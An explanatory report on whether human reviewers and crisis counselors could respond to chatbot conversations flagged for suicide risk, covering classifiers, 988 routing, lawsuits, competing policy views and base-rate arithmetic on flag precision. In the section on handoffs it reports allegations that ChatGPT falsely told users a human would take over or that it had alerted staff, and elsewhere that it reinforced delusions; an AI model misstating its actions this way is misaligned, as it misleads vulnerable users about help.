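# Can human counselors answer the conversations that chatbots flag? Volume, staffing and triage

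## How a chatbot conversation comes to need a person

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the best known, had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. People ask it for recipes, homework help and computer code, and some tell it that they want to die. OpenAI estimated that more than a million people do so, according to an October 2025 report by WKBW, a Buffalo television station.

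Crisis lines, where trained people talk with someone in distress by telephone, text or chat, have dealt with such conversations for much longer. Chatbot companies already direct users to these lines, and since 2025 OpenAI has also shown some conversations about self-harm to its own staff. How far either practice could expand depends on how many people are available, how quickly they can respond, and what happens to a user's message before a person sees it, if anyone does.

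### From a message to a flag

Ruth, an invented user, is a 41-year-old bookkeeper who asks a chatbot late one evening for help with a letter to her landlord. An hour later, the conversation has moved to her debts, and she writes that everyone would manage better without her. Twenty minutes after that, she writes that she does not expect to be alive next week.

Her messages pass through a classifier, which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. This kind of classifier turns text into numbers. OpenAI offers one free to outside developers, and according to its guide, *Moderation*, it accepts text and images but not audio. OpenAI's technical reference lists separate scores for self-harm in general, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions.

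Suppose that Ruth's letter scores 0.01 for intent, her remark about everyone managing without her scores 0.40, and her last message scores 0.93 (all three figures are invented). An automated system flags a conversation that may show a risk of serious harm, which here means one with a message that scores above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 catches only the last message. A threshold of 0.35 also catches the earlier remark, twenty minutes sooner, along with many remarks by people who are merely tired.

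In a sample output from OpenAI, a hate score of 0.95 is marked "true" and a self-harm score of 0.08 is marked "false". The threshold need not be 0.5. In a developers' forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a puzzled user posted the scores of an image that the system had flagged for violence at about 0.35.

The score describes a piece of text, not the probability that Ruth will attempt suicide, so a novelist drafting a death scene may score as high as she does. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thoughts. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit developing industry-wide guidance, observed that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different ways that are often opaque to outsiders.

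Next, the chatbot's reply changes. In Claude, the flag itself brings up a banner with links to human helplines, which the company ThroughLine supplies. ChatGPT relies more on training. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it trains the model to answer supportively and to direct suicidal users to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. Classifiers also block answers that break its safety rules. A company can also switch models mid-conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to more capable models. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said the safety features that OpenAI and Meta were then introducing were encouraging but incremental (DRG News, 2025).

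OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that both layers can fail. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The model's training also weakened over long exchanges, such as Ruth's, which has lasted an hour and twenty minutes. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its rules forbid.

So far no human has seen any of this. A handoff is any step that moves a flagged user from the chatbot towards a person. In a referral, Ruth sees a helpline number and has to dial it herself. In a warm transfer, the service connects her to a counselor who already knows why she is coming. Crisis lines use warm transfers among themselves, and the Washington State Department of Health (2024) values them because they spare people from telling their story repeatedly. In human review, a trained person reads Ruth's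 conversation and decides what to do, without talking to her.

Users cannot always tell which of these has happened, if any. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* summarizes two alleged examples from suits filed in November 2025. When Zane Shamblin sent a final goodbye message, ChatGPT reportedly replied that a human would take over. It also assured another user, Allan Brooks, that it had alerted OpenAI's employees, though the Social Media Victims Law Center says it had no way to do so.

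### Reading, deciding and counseling

People who call for "a human" to step in tend not to distinguish between three jobs. The first is to read the conversation and judge whether the flag is right. The second is to decide whether the company should do nothing, ban the user, message a relative or call the police. The third is to counsel the user, which means talking with them for as long as they need.

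Deciding what to do about a flagged conversation can take more work than reading it, as a case from June 2025 shows. OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke its rules and sent the case to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained to a Canadian minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had violated company policy and whether to tell the police. Their task did not include counseling the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but found no credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer such an account to the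 police under its revised criteria.

Software can also act before a person reads the conversation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California suit in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for activity related to mass casualty weapons, and that a human team reviewed the account only the next day. Some cases reach staff through user reports or third parties instead of a flag, and Anthropic keeps separate procedures for these.

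When a ChatGPT conversation is flagged for self-harm, OpenAI's reviewers read it and decide whether to alert someone close to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes this review for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, whose parents have been alerted this way since September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same step for adults, who since May 2026 have been able to name a friend or relative in advance to be notified. Any conversation that follows is left to the parent, friend or relative.

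A crisis counselor is a trained volunteer or employee who answers calls, texts or chats on a crisis line and need not be a licensed clinician. The State Justice Institute's *Crisis Call Centers* outlines a model in which clinicians oversee triage, the sorting of people by urgency, and other trained staff work alongside them. According to the 988 Lifeline (2022), counselors listen, work out what the caller is going through, give support and connect the caller with further help. A reviewer is finished with Ruth after reading her conversation and making a decision, but a counselor is busy for as long as Ruth keeps talking and can do little for anyone else in that time. A company with plenty of reviewers could therefore still have no counselors available to talk to its users.

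### How a contact travels through 988

In the United States, most referrals go to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a national number that opened in July 2022. A network of local crisis centers, about 180 at launch, staffs the line, and each center chooses its own coverage area and opening hours.

If Ruth dials 988, she first hears a menu. Callers can press 1 for the Veterans Crisis Line or 2 for Spanish-speaking counselors. Slides from FMHAC, a forensic mental health association in California, show a third option for LGBTQ+ youth. SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the line, does not include that option in the current list in its *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, last updated in March 2026. Ruth presses nothing, and the system sends her to a local center.

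The network used to choose a "local" center by the area code of her phone, which was a poor guide to location for anyone who had moved and kept the number. In September 2024 it began to route calls by the caller's location instead, according to Axios' *988 begins routing calls based on location* (2024). It uses an approximate position from cell towers, which the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) distinguishes from the pinpoint location that the emergency number 911 relies on. The change began with the three largest carriers, whose customers made up about half of 988's volume. At that time the network still routed texts by area code and online chats by ZIP code, according to the Washington health department. A chatbot user who preferred typing might therefore have reached a different center by text or chat than by phone.

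If nobody at the local center picks up within a set time, the call rolls over to a national backup center. Chats and texts roll over the same way. SAMHSA measures the average time to answer from when the system sends the contact to the chosen service, so the figure leaves out the minutes Ruth spent hesitating over the number or listening to the menu. Backup prevents many unanswered calls, but John Draper, who then led the Lifeline, told Good Morning America in 2022 that the more calls local centers pass on, the longer people wait.

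The counselor who finally answers Ruth knows nothing about the past eighty minutes. The chatbot gave her a number but sent the counselor no information, so Ruth has to start over.

### Why the question arose in 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Other cases became public in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a 29-year-old woman whose mother wrote about her death in *The New York Times*.

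The Raine case stood out because it included a count of flagged messages. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues drew up for Adam Raine's parents, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181, or slightly less than half, scored above 50 percent, and 23 scored above 90 percent. The complaint says the pace rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have ended the exchanges, redirected Adam or passed the messages to human reviewers. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text.

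If the figures are right, a reviewer who opened only the messages scored above 90 percent would have had 23 to read over about seven months, a light load for one user. The reviewer might still have missed the last and most dangerous moment, because according to the lawyers, the final image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm. They argue that analyzing whole conversations, rather than single messages, would have exposed his growing isolation and his farewells.

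In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. Its lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", and that he had described reaching out to people who ignored him, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of the company to shift liability.

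The counts of more than 100 referrals by ChatGPT and 377 flags by its classifiers are consistent because they measure different things. A referral leaves the next step to the user, and a flag has no further effect unless someone has arranged for it to be sent somewhere.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

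OpenAI's own post from the day of the lawsuit fits this account. It describes human review for users who plan to harm others and says the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. The Tumbler Ridge account had reached human reviewers that June, two months after Adam's death. OpenAI therefore had reviewers and a way to send them conversations, which supports the family's claim that it could have used both for self-harm cases. The complaint does not establish whether a small team built for rarer threats could have handled the self-harm flags of every user.

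Seven more suits made the same allegation about unused human review in November 2025, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, and by February 2026 a court had coordinated some of these cases into a single California proceeding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. A company that searches will find far more people like Ruth. If every serious flag went to a person, could enough people answer in time?

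## Four views on who should respond

Some clinicians, bereaved parents and legislators want a person to answer every serious flag. OpenAI and some suicide prevention groups want the chatbot to reply well and refer the user to a helpline. Crisis lines that already rank their contacts offer a third model, in which counselors take the most urgent cases first. Others, including people who have been suicidal, object to strangers reading these conversations without the user's permission. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

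### A trained person for every serious flag

Laura Reiley, a journalist, lost her daughter Sophie Rottenberg to suicide in February 2025. Sophie, 29, had confided for months in ChatGPT, using a prompt that made it play a therapist called Harry. Around early November she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and it urged her to reach out to someone. In *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), Reiley asked whether OpenAI should have programmed ChatGPT to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

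Reiley compares the chatbot with a human therapist. She told Stephanie Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, that many depressed people say they wish they were dead, but that naming the day is more serious. A therapist who hears this, she said, has an ethical and often a legal duty to act, for example by alerting the authorities or discussing inpatient treatment. She told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that such a statement to a chatbot should also prompt an alert to the authorities. Maria Raine, Adam's mother and herself a therapist, made the same complaint to California lawmakers, telling them that "no one was notified," Kate Wolffe reported for *The Sacramento Bee*.

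Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, wants a clinician to respond. She said in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that people who intend to die need "a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment" and who can get them into care. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, explained in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) why human connection matters. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A person who gives up an hour to listen contradicts that belief in a way that a chatbot can't, because a chatbot doesn't give up any time.

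In California, Assembly member Gail Pellerin has put a version of this view into a bill, AB 1988. After a user's second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis provider that sponsors the bill, argues that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes, in a letter excerpted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Pellerin likewise says that "every minute matters". The bill passed two committees by votes of 14–0 and 16–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). The full Assembly then passed it, but a Senate committee cancelled three hearings on it in June 2026 at Pellerin's request, according to GovBuddy's *AB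 1988* (2026).

The bill would require less than Wilcox wants. The moderator could be any employee or agent of the company, would need no clinical training, and would decide what to do about the user without having to counsel them. An earlier version, reproduced in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), required only a 20-minute pause, with no moderator. Reiley, Wilcox and Pellerin all want a human involved. That person could be a police officer in Reiley's view, but is a clinician in Wilcox's and a company reviewer in Pellerin's.

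### A good reply and a referral

ChatGPT's supportive replies and referrals put this view into practice, but OpenAI does not present the chatbot as a replacement for counselors. OpenAI's user page *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* says that talking to a crisis counselor reduces distress and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. It advises users who find the line busy to keep trying or switch to text or chat.

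Some suicide prevention groups have also backed referral. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) describes how the Oregon nonprofit championed a law requiring companies to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to services such as 988. Didi Hirsch and Lines for Life both work in suicide prevention, but they disagree on how much to ask of chatbot companies.

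The best argument for referral is that, with more than a million users in crisis a week, any human response is likely to involve a wait. OpenAI did not make this argument in its August 2025 post about such users. Suppose that Ruth, the bookkeeper, sends her last message at eleven at night and a reviewer opens it at midnight. A chatbot that keeps talking to her can answer in seconds, ask whether she is safe and suggest whom to call. If it instead stops conversing, as AB 1988 would require after a second alarming message, she spends that hour with only a helpline number, which she could have had anyway. Waiting for the reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewer can do enough good to make up for the hour without a reply.

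Josh Golin runs Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, he said it was hard to imagine that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly. He meant this as a reason to distrust OpenAI's promises, but a supporter of referral could accept it and conclude that the chatbot's own reply has to be good.

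For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. A third of the users feared that people would judge them. About a quarter did not want to burden anyone, and one described "wanting to speak to something that doesn't have to hold a burden". So the belief that Lockman says makes human contact valuable also keeps some people from seeking it.

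Ajmani and colleagues want the chatbot to connect users with other people. It would first reduce the immediate danger, then help the user work out whom to contact and what to say. They think a helpline number alone is too little for someone who is not ready to call. One of their respondents grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". By this standard, many existing referrals do too little to connect users with other people.

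It is also unclear whether companies can be trusted to build such a chatbot. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) argues that a safe one would have to be less engaging and less flattering, and therefore less profitable. According to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), he thinks people with suicidal thoughts should not discuss them with chatbots at all. His position falls outside the four views, which all start from the fact that people already do.

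### People for the most urgent cases

Crisis Text Line, an American service that works only by text message, uses software to help with triage and training, but human counselors handle every conversation. Neville explains in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (2025) that crisis services have tools that scan messages for words and phrases suggesting high risk, so that the most urgent cases reach a counselor quickly.

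A chatbot company could use the same method with one change. Software would rank the flagged users, counselors would start at the top, and the chatbot would keep talking with everyone the counselors had not reached. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who runs the website Speaking of Suicide, has proposed something similar. She wants AI companies to hire permanent teams of mental health professionals who could take over conversations with people who intend to act soon. She calls the salaries negligible for a company then valued at $500 billion.

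In a hypothetical case, ten users are flagged at once, but only one has a plan for tonight. One counselor is free, and each conversation takes half an hour. If the counselor takes the users in random order, the person with the plan waits two and a quarter hours on average. If software ranks the users correctly, that person doesn't wait at all. But if it mistakenly ranks that person last, the wait is four and a half hours, twice the average for random order.

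Mental health services apply a related principle, stepped care, in which patients start with the lightest treatment likely to help and move up if it fails. AB 1988 also has steps, but users move up when they repeat an alarming message, however severe the first one was. A single message announcing a plan for tonight therefore brings only a warning and a referral, while a vaguer wish to hurt oneself, expressed twice, brings in the human moderator. Supporters of triage would want the moderator to handle the first case and the second to get the warning.

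### No strangers without consent

In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), Freedenthal warns against automatic reporting, drawing on her own experience. At 25, she wrote a suicide note telling her parents that she had deliberately hidden her intentions from them. Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear that whoever they tell will call 911 and the police will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will. She predicts that far fewer suicidal people will confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else.

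This argument is practical as well as moral, because chatbots can flag only the thoughts that people write down. If people stop writing them down, the company has nothing to detect, counselors have nobody to call, and users lose an outlet. A widow who commented on Freedenthal's post credited ChatGPT with saving her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal "and not have someone call the police".

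Another reader objected that chatbots have given people harmful advice, so nobody should assume that confiding in one is safe. Freedenthal replied that chatbots must first meet minimum safety conditions. Once they do, she believes adults should be able to disclose suicidal thoughts to them without fear of losing their autonomy.

Sophie Rottenberg's prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*. The chatbot suggested professional help anyway, but it told nobody. Reiley saw the secrecy as part of the danger, while a defender of consent would see an adult's explicit refusal. Reiley takes that objection seriously. She told Hepburn that many people use chatbots because a chatbot cannot "rat them out", and that she did not know the answer.

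In 2022 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, condemned Crisis Text Line for sharing anonymized conversations with a for-profit spin-off, as Neville recounts. Crisis Text Line soon ended the arrangement. The dispute concerned commercial use of data, not reviewers trying to save someone's life, but Neville's point about consent applies to both. People in crisis may be in no state to read or understand a privacy policy, so on this reasoning a notice in the terms of service that staff may read flagged chats would not amount to permission.

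Someone can value consent without preferring chatbots. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line, promises callers that people lead its support and machine learning does not shape it. Neville wants callers who choose such a service to be able to rely on that promise.

### Where the views fit together

Asking users in advance whom to contact removes much of the conflict. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has lived with suicidal thoughts herself, held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts. She told NPR that they liked the idea of naming a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. OpenAI's opt-in feature now allows this. Lockman welcomes the feature as another chance for human support, but doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will sign up. It would only partly satisfy Wilcox, because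 a friend is not a trained counselor.

The chatbot could also ask Ruth at the time whether she wants a counselor, and keep talking with her until one is free. Her wait would depend on triage. She would have agreed to the handoff, and she would eventually reach a trained person without being left in silence. In August 2025, OpenAI was considering something similar, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, though the aim was to help people before an acute crisis.

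With unlimited counselors, supporters of triage would have little reason to turn anyone away, and their disagreement with Wilcox would mostly disappear. The harder conflict arises when Ruth has named a day and refuses the offer. Reiley would alert someone. Freedenthal's warning implies that each such alert teaches other users to keep quiet. But she also wants professionals to review sensitive conversations constantly for safety lapses, and some users would object to that even if nobody called the police. Evidence can show what harm an override does and whom it saves, but people could agree on that and still disagree about whether an adult's refusal should stand.

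### The facts in dispute

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it said that full-time employees reviewed all flagged content before notifying a parent and that it aimed to send the notice within an hour. Speaking to Engadget, Golin asked how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, asked whether anyone should trust the classifiers that flag the chats. Their questions concern teenagers, but the four views differ on similar questions about users of all ages.

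- **True volume.** If few users are in serious danger and classifiers can pick them out, a person for each one becomes realistic. A very large number favors referral or triage. If most flags are wrong, the case for consent grows stronger, because strangers would mostly be reading the conversations of people who were never at risk.
- **Available staff.** A large pool of people able and willing to do the work would help those who want a human for every serious flag. A small pool favors triage, and a pool that existing callers already exhaust favors leaving most conversations to the chatbot.
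- **Tolerable delay.** Sophie announced her plan about three months before she died, which left time for even a slow human response. If most people give days of warning, human review and triage both gain. If the danger usually peaks within minutes, the chatbot's immediate reply matters most.
- **Reliability of ranking.** Triage depends on this more than any other approach does. If neither software nor reviewers can tell who is likely to act soon, its supporters must fall back on reaching everyone or on improving the reply that everyone gets.
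- **Benefit of a human over a chatbot.** A large benefit supports Wilcox, and also supports triage when counselors are scarce. A small one supports referral to a helpline only for users who want it, with the chatbot doing most of the work. The comparison has to include people who stop confiding once they know that someone may read their messages. If there are many of them, Freedenthal's warning could outweigh the good that counselors do for those who keep talking.
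- **Cost.** If Freedenthal is right that the salaries are negligible, a company can hardly plead expense against hiring counselors. High costs favor triage or referral. But referral can look cheaper than it is, because the chatbot company saves money while a crisis line, often with public funding, pays the person who answers.

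## How many people are flagged, and how many flags are wrong

OpenAI appears to be the only large chatbot company that has publicly estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". About 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and little need for sleep). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian news outlet The Daily Aus calculated in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* that the two rates came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

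In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At a rate of 0.15%, that is 1.8 million people a week. This assumes that all 1.2 billion use ChatGPT and that the rate has not changed. The second assumption is weaker, because the number of users has grown by half since the rate was estimated, and the new users may confide in the chatbot either more or less than earlier users did.

On the same assumptions, 840,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI found that its categories overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice. The combined total is between 1.8 million and 2.6 million.

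OpenAI called the rates an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its methods and its users change, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. The first measure also covers only explicit signs. Ruth's message that she does not expect to be alive next week would presumably count, but her earlier remark that everyone would manage better without her might not. That remark fits better in a second, broader measure, the 0.05% of messages that contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

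### What the companies have disclosed since

OpenAI has written about the subject again but has not updated the rate. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the dangerous cases only as much rarer than the hundreds of millions of safe interactions each day. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The Reuters story about it, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), gives figures for time spent and breaks taken but none for self-harm flags.

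Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk contains no volumes or error rates. In July 2026, Meta announced that it would alert parents when teenagers' chats with its AI suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). Meta, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, do not appear to have published a weekly rate like OpenAI's.

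Any industry-wide figure therefore has to start from one company's first estimate. The total would be larger than 1.8 million, by an unknown amount, because people confide in other chatbots too.

### Users, conversations, messages and flags

Headlines about "a million conversations" and "a million users" may describe quite different amounts of work, because one user can account for many flagged messages. Adam Raine would count as one user in a weekly total, but his parents' lawyers counted 377 flagged messages over about seven months. The Daily Aus reported that he and the chatbot together mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times.

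OpenAI's two suicide rates show the same gap on a larger scale. If each of the 1.2 billion users sent 20 messages a week (an invented figure), the total would be 24 billion, and 0.05% of that is 12 million. A team that opened every such message would have nearly seven times as many items to read as a team that opened one file for each of the 1.8 million users. OpenAI gave no rate per conversation, but the number of such conversations would probably fall between the other two counts.

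The number of flags depends on the product's design as well as its users. After Claude shows a crisis banner, it does not show another for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Ruth's two alarming messages, sent twenty minutes apart, would therefore produce one banner. A company that counts every message scoring above 0.35 would record two flags.

Weekly figures also can't be multiplied into yearly ones, because the same person can be counted in more than one week. Sophie Rottenberg announced her plan about three months before she died, and someone who talks about suicide for that long could appear in a dozen weekly counts. A weekly count of 1.8 million people could mean anything from 1.8 million people a year, if the same people came back every week, to 94 million, if nobody came back.

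These figures are all worldwide. OpenAI has not broken its estimate down by country, so we don't know how many of these people are in the United States and could reach 988. If Americans show these signs at the average rate, each 10% of ChatGPT's users living in the United States would account for 180,000 of the 1.8 million. The rate could well differ between countries, since people in some places have few other ways to get help and people in others are reluctant to mention suicide.

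### Why an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

Three measures describe how well a system flags people. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who are at risk, and it matters most to a reviewer, who sees only the flags.

Precision depends on the other two measures and on prevalence, the share of all users who are at risk:

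precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The numerator is the share of all users whom the system flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share whom it flags by mistake.

If 0.15% of 1.2 billion users are at risk, that is 1.8 million people. A system with 90% sensitivity would flag 1.62 million of them and miss 180,000. With 99.5% specificity, it would also wrongly flag one in 200 of the other 1,198 million users, or about 6 million people. Only 21% of the 7.6 million flags would be right, so if reviewers opened every flagged conversation, about four in five of the people whose conversations they read would not be at risk. For people who object to strangers reading private conversations, that is about 6 million unjustified intrusions a week.

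At 99.9% specificity, the false flags fall to 1.2 million. The system then flags 2.8 million users, about 57% of them correctly. Improving sensitivity raises precision much less. At 99.5% specificity, a system that caught 99% of people at risk would miss 18,000 people instead of 180,000, but still only 23% of its flags would be right.

In a footnote, OpenAI compared flagging conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false flags in order to find enough of the real cases.

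That footnote is a reason to doubt the 0.15% figure. OpenAI did not publish the error rates of the system that produced the estimate or say whether it had corrected for them. If it made no correction and the system had 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true rate would be about 0.06%, or 670,000 people a week. If the system instead made no false flags but caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.3%, or 3.6 million. Both scenarios are hypothetical but hardly extreme, and their results differ by a factor of five, so 1.8 million is best read as an order of magnitude.

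A company can improve precision by adding a second check, either by slower software or by a person. If a second check of all 7.6 million flagged users recognizes 95% of the real cases and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 1.8 million flags remain, and 84% of them are right. The second check wrongly dismisses another 81,000 people at risk. These figures hold only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check, which is optimistic, since a message that misleads the first check will often mislead the second.

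Better detection can remove most of the false flags, but it can't bring the number of flags far below the number of people who are really at risk. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, having a person respond to every serious flag would require enough staff for well over a million users a week, even with excellent software.

### How well real systems have done

A specificity of 99.5% is a demanding assumption. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports results for a filter that detects several kinds of crisis. For suicide, the filter had 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity, with 4 missed cases and 17 false flags. Its precision was 87.5%, but these figures imply that roughly 120 of about 900 texts in the test set were suicidal, or one in seven. Among ChatGPT's users, the figure is closer to one in 700, and at that prevalence about 6% of the filter's suicide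 flags would be correct. Precision for psychosis would also be about 6%, because the condition is rarer, even though the filter's specificity was higher, at 99.0%.

Test sets contain so many suicidal texts because a random sample would have too few to measure sensitivity. A researcher who drew 900 ordinary ChatGPT users at random would expect to find only one or two people at risk. Adding suicidal texts solves this problem but makes the measured precision misleading.

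Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash, tested its detection on real conversations instead. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. To check the model, clinicians read a random 600 of them without knowing its results, and found six real cases. The model had flagged all six in at least three of its four assessments. It had also flagged five conversations in which the clinicians found no such signs.

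That gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%. Real cases made up 1% of the conversations, as one might expect in a mental health app, and almost half of the flags were still wrong. With only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge might miss nearly half of the real cases in a larger sample.

The table applies these results to 1.2 billion weekly users with a prevalence of 0.15%. It assumes each system's error rates apply once per user per week.

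| Assumed performance | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users flagged per week | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 99.5% | 7.6 million | 21% |
| Worked example, fewer false flags | 90% | 99.9% | 2.8 million | 57% |
| Judge tested by Stamatis and colleagues | 100% | 99.2% | 12 million | 15% |
| Filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* | 96.7% | 97.8% | 28 million | 6% |

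The figures in the last two rows are rough estimates. Given the uncertainty in the judge's specificity alone, its precision could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. Both systems' criteria also differed somewhat from those of OpenAI, which counted only explicit signs of planning or intent.

Treating errors as if they could happen only once a week per user probably makes all four rows look better than they should. A system that checks every conversation can make a mistake in each one. If a user who is not at risk has ten conversations a week, each with a separate 0.5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is nearly 5%. Across ChatGPT's users that would be 59 million people, compared with 6 million in the worked example. The real number would be lower because false flags tend to fall on the same people. A novelist writing a death scene, for example, may be flagged every evening.

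Clinicians reviewing Ash's conversations struggled with the flags from 10,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of this scale. Ash also has a live classifier, separate from the judge, which shows a banner with crisis resources during the conversation. For September, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the live classifier had missed. The clinicians found nothing in 231 of these 276 conversations. They couldn't keep up with this volume, so for December the team sent them only conversations that the judge had flagged at least three times out of four. That reduced the number to 68, of which 33 were false flags.

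In the same audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations over the two months with suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the live classifier had missed. The classifier had caught 456 others that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real, it caught at most 85% of the real cases the judge flagged. Ash's replies included crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, but a reviewer who relied on the classifier would not have known about any of them.

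Slingshot AI tested its own product on users who had volunteered their data, and people who hide things may be less likely to volunteer. Its random sample of 600 still gives a better idea of precision in everyday use than a test set full of suicidal texts.

Outside testers usually see only the result of the flagging process. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, describes a published test of a consumer health chatbot. The chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 invented cases of suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 29% on a very small sample.

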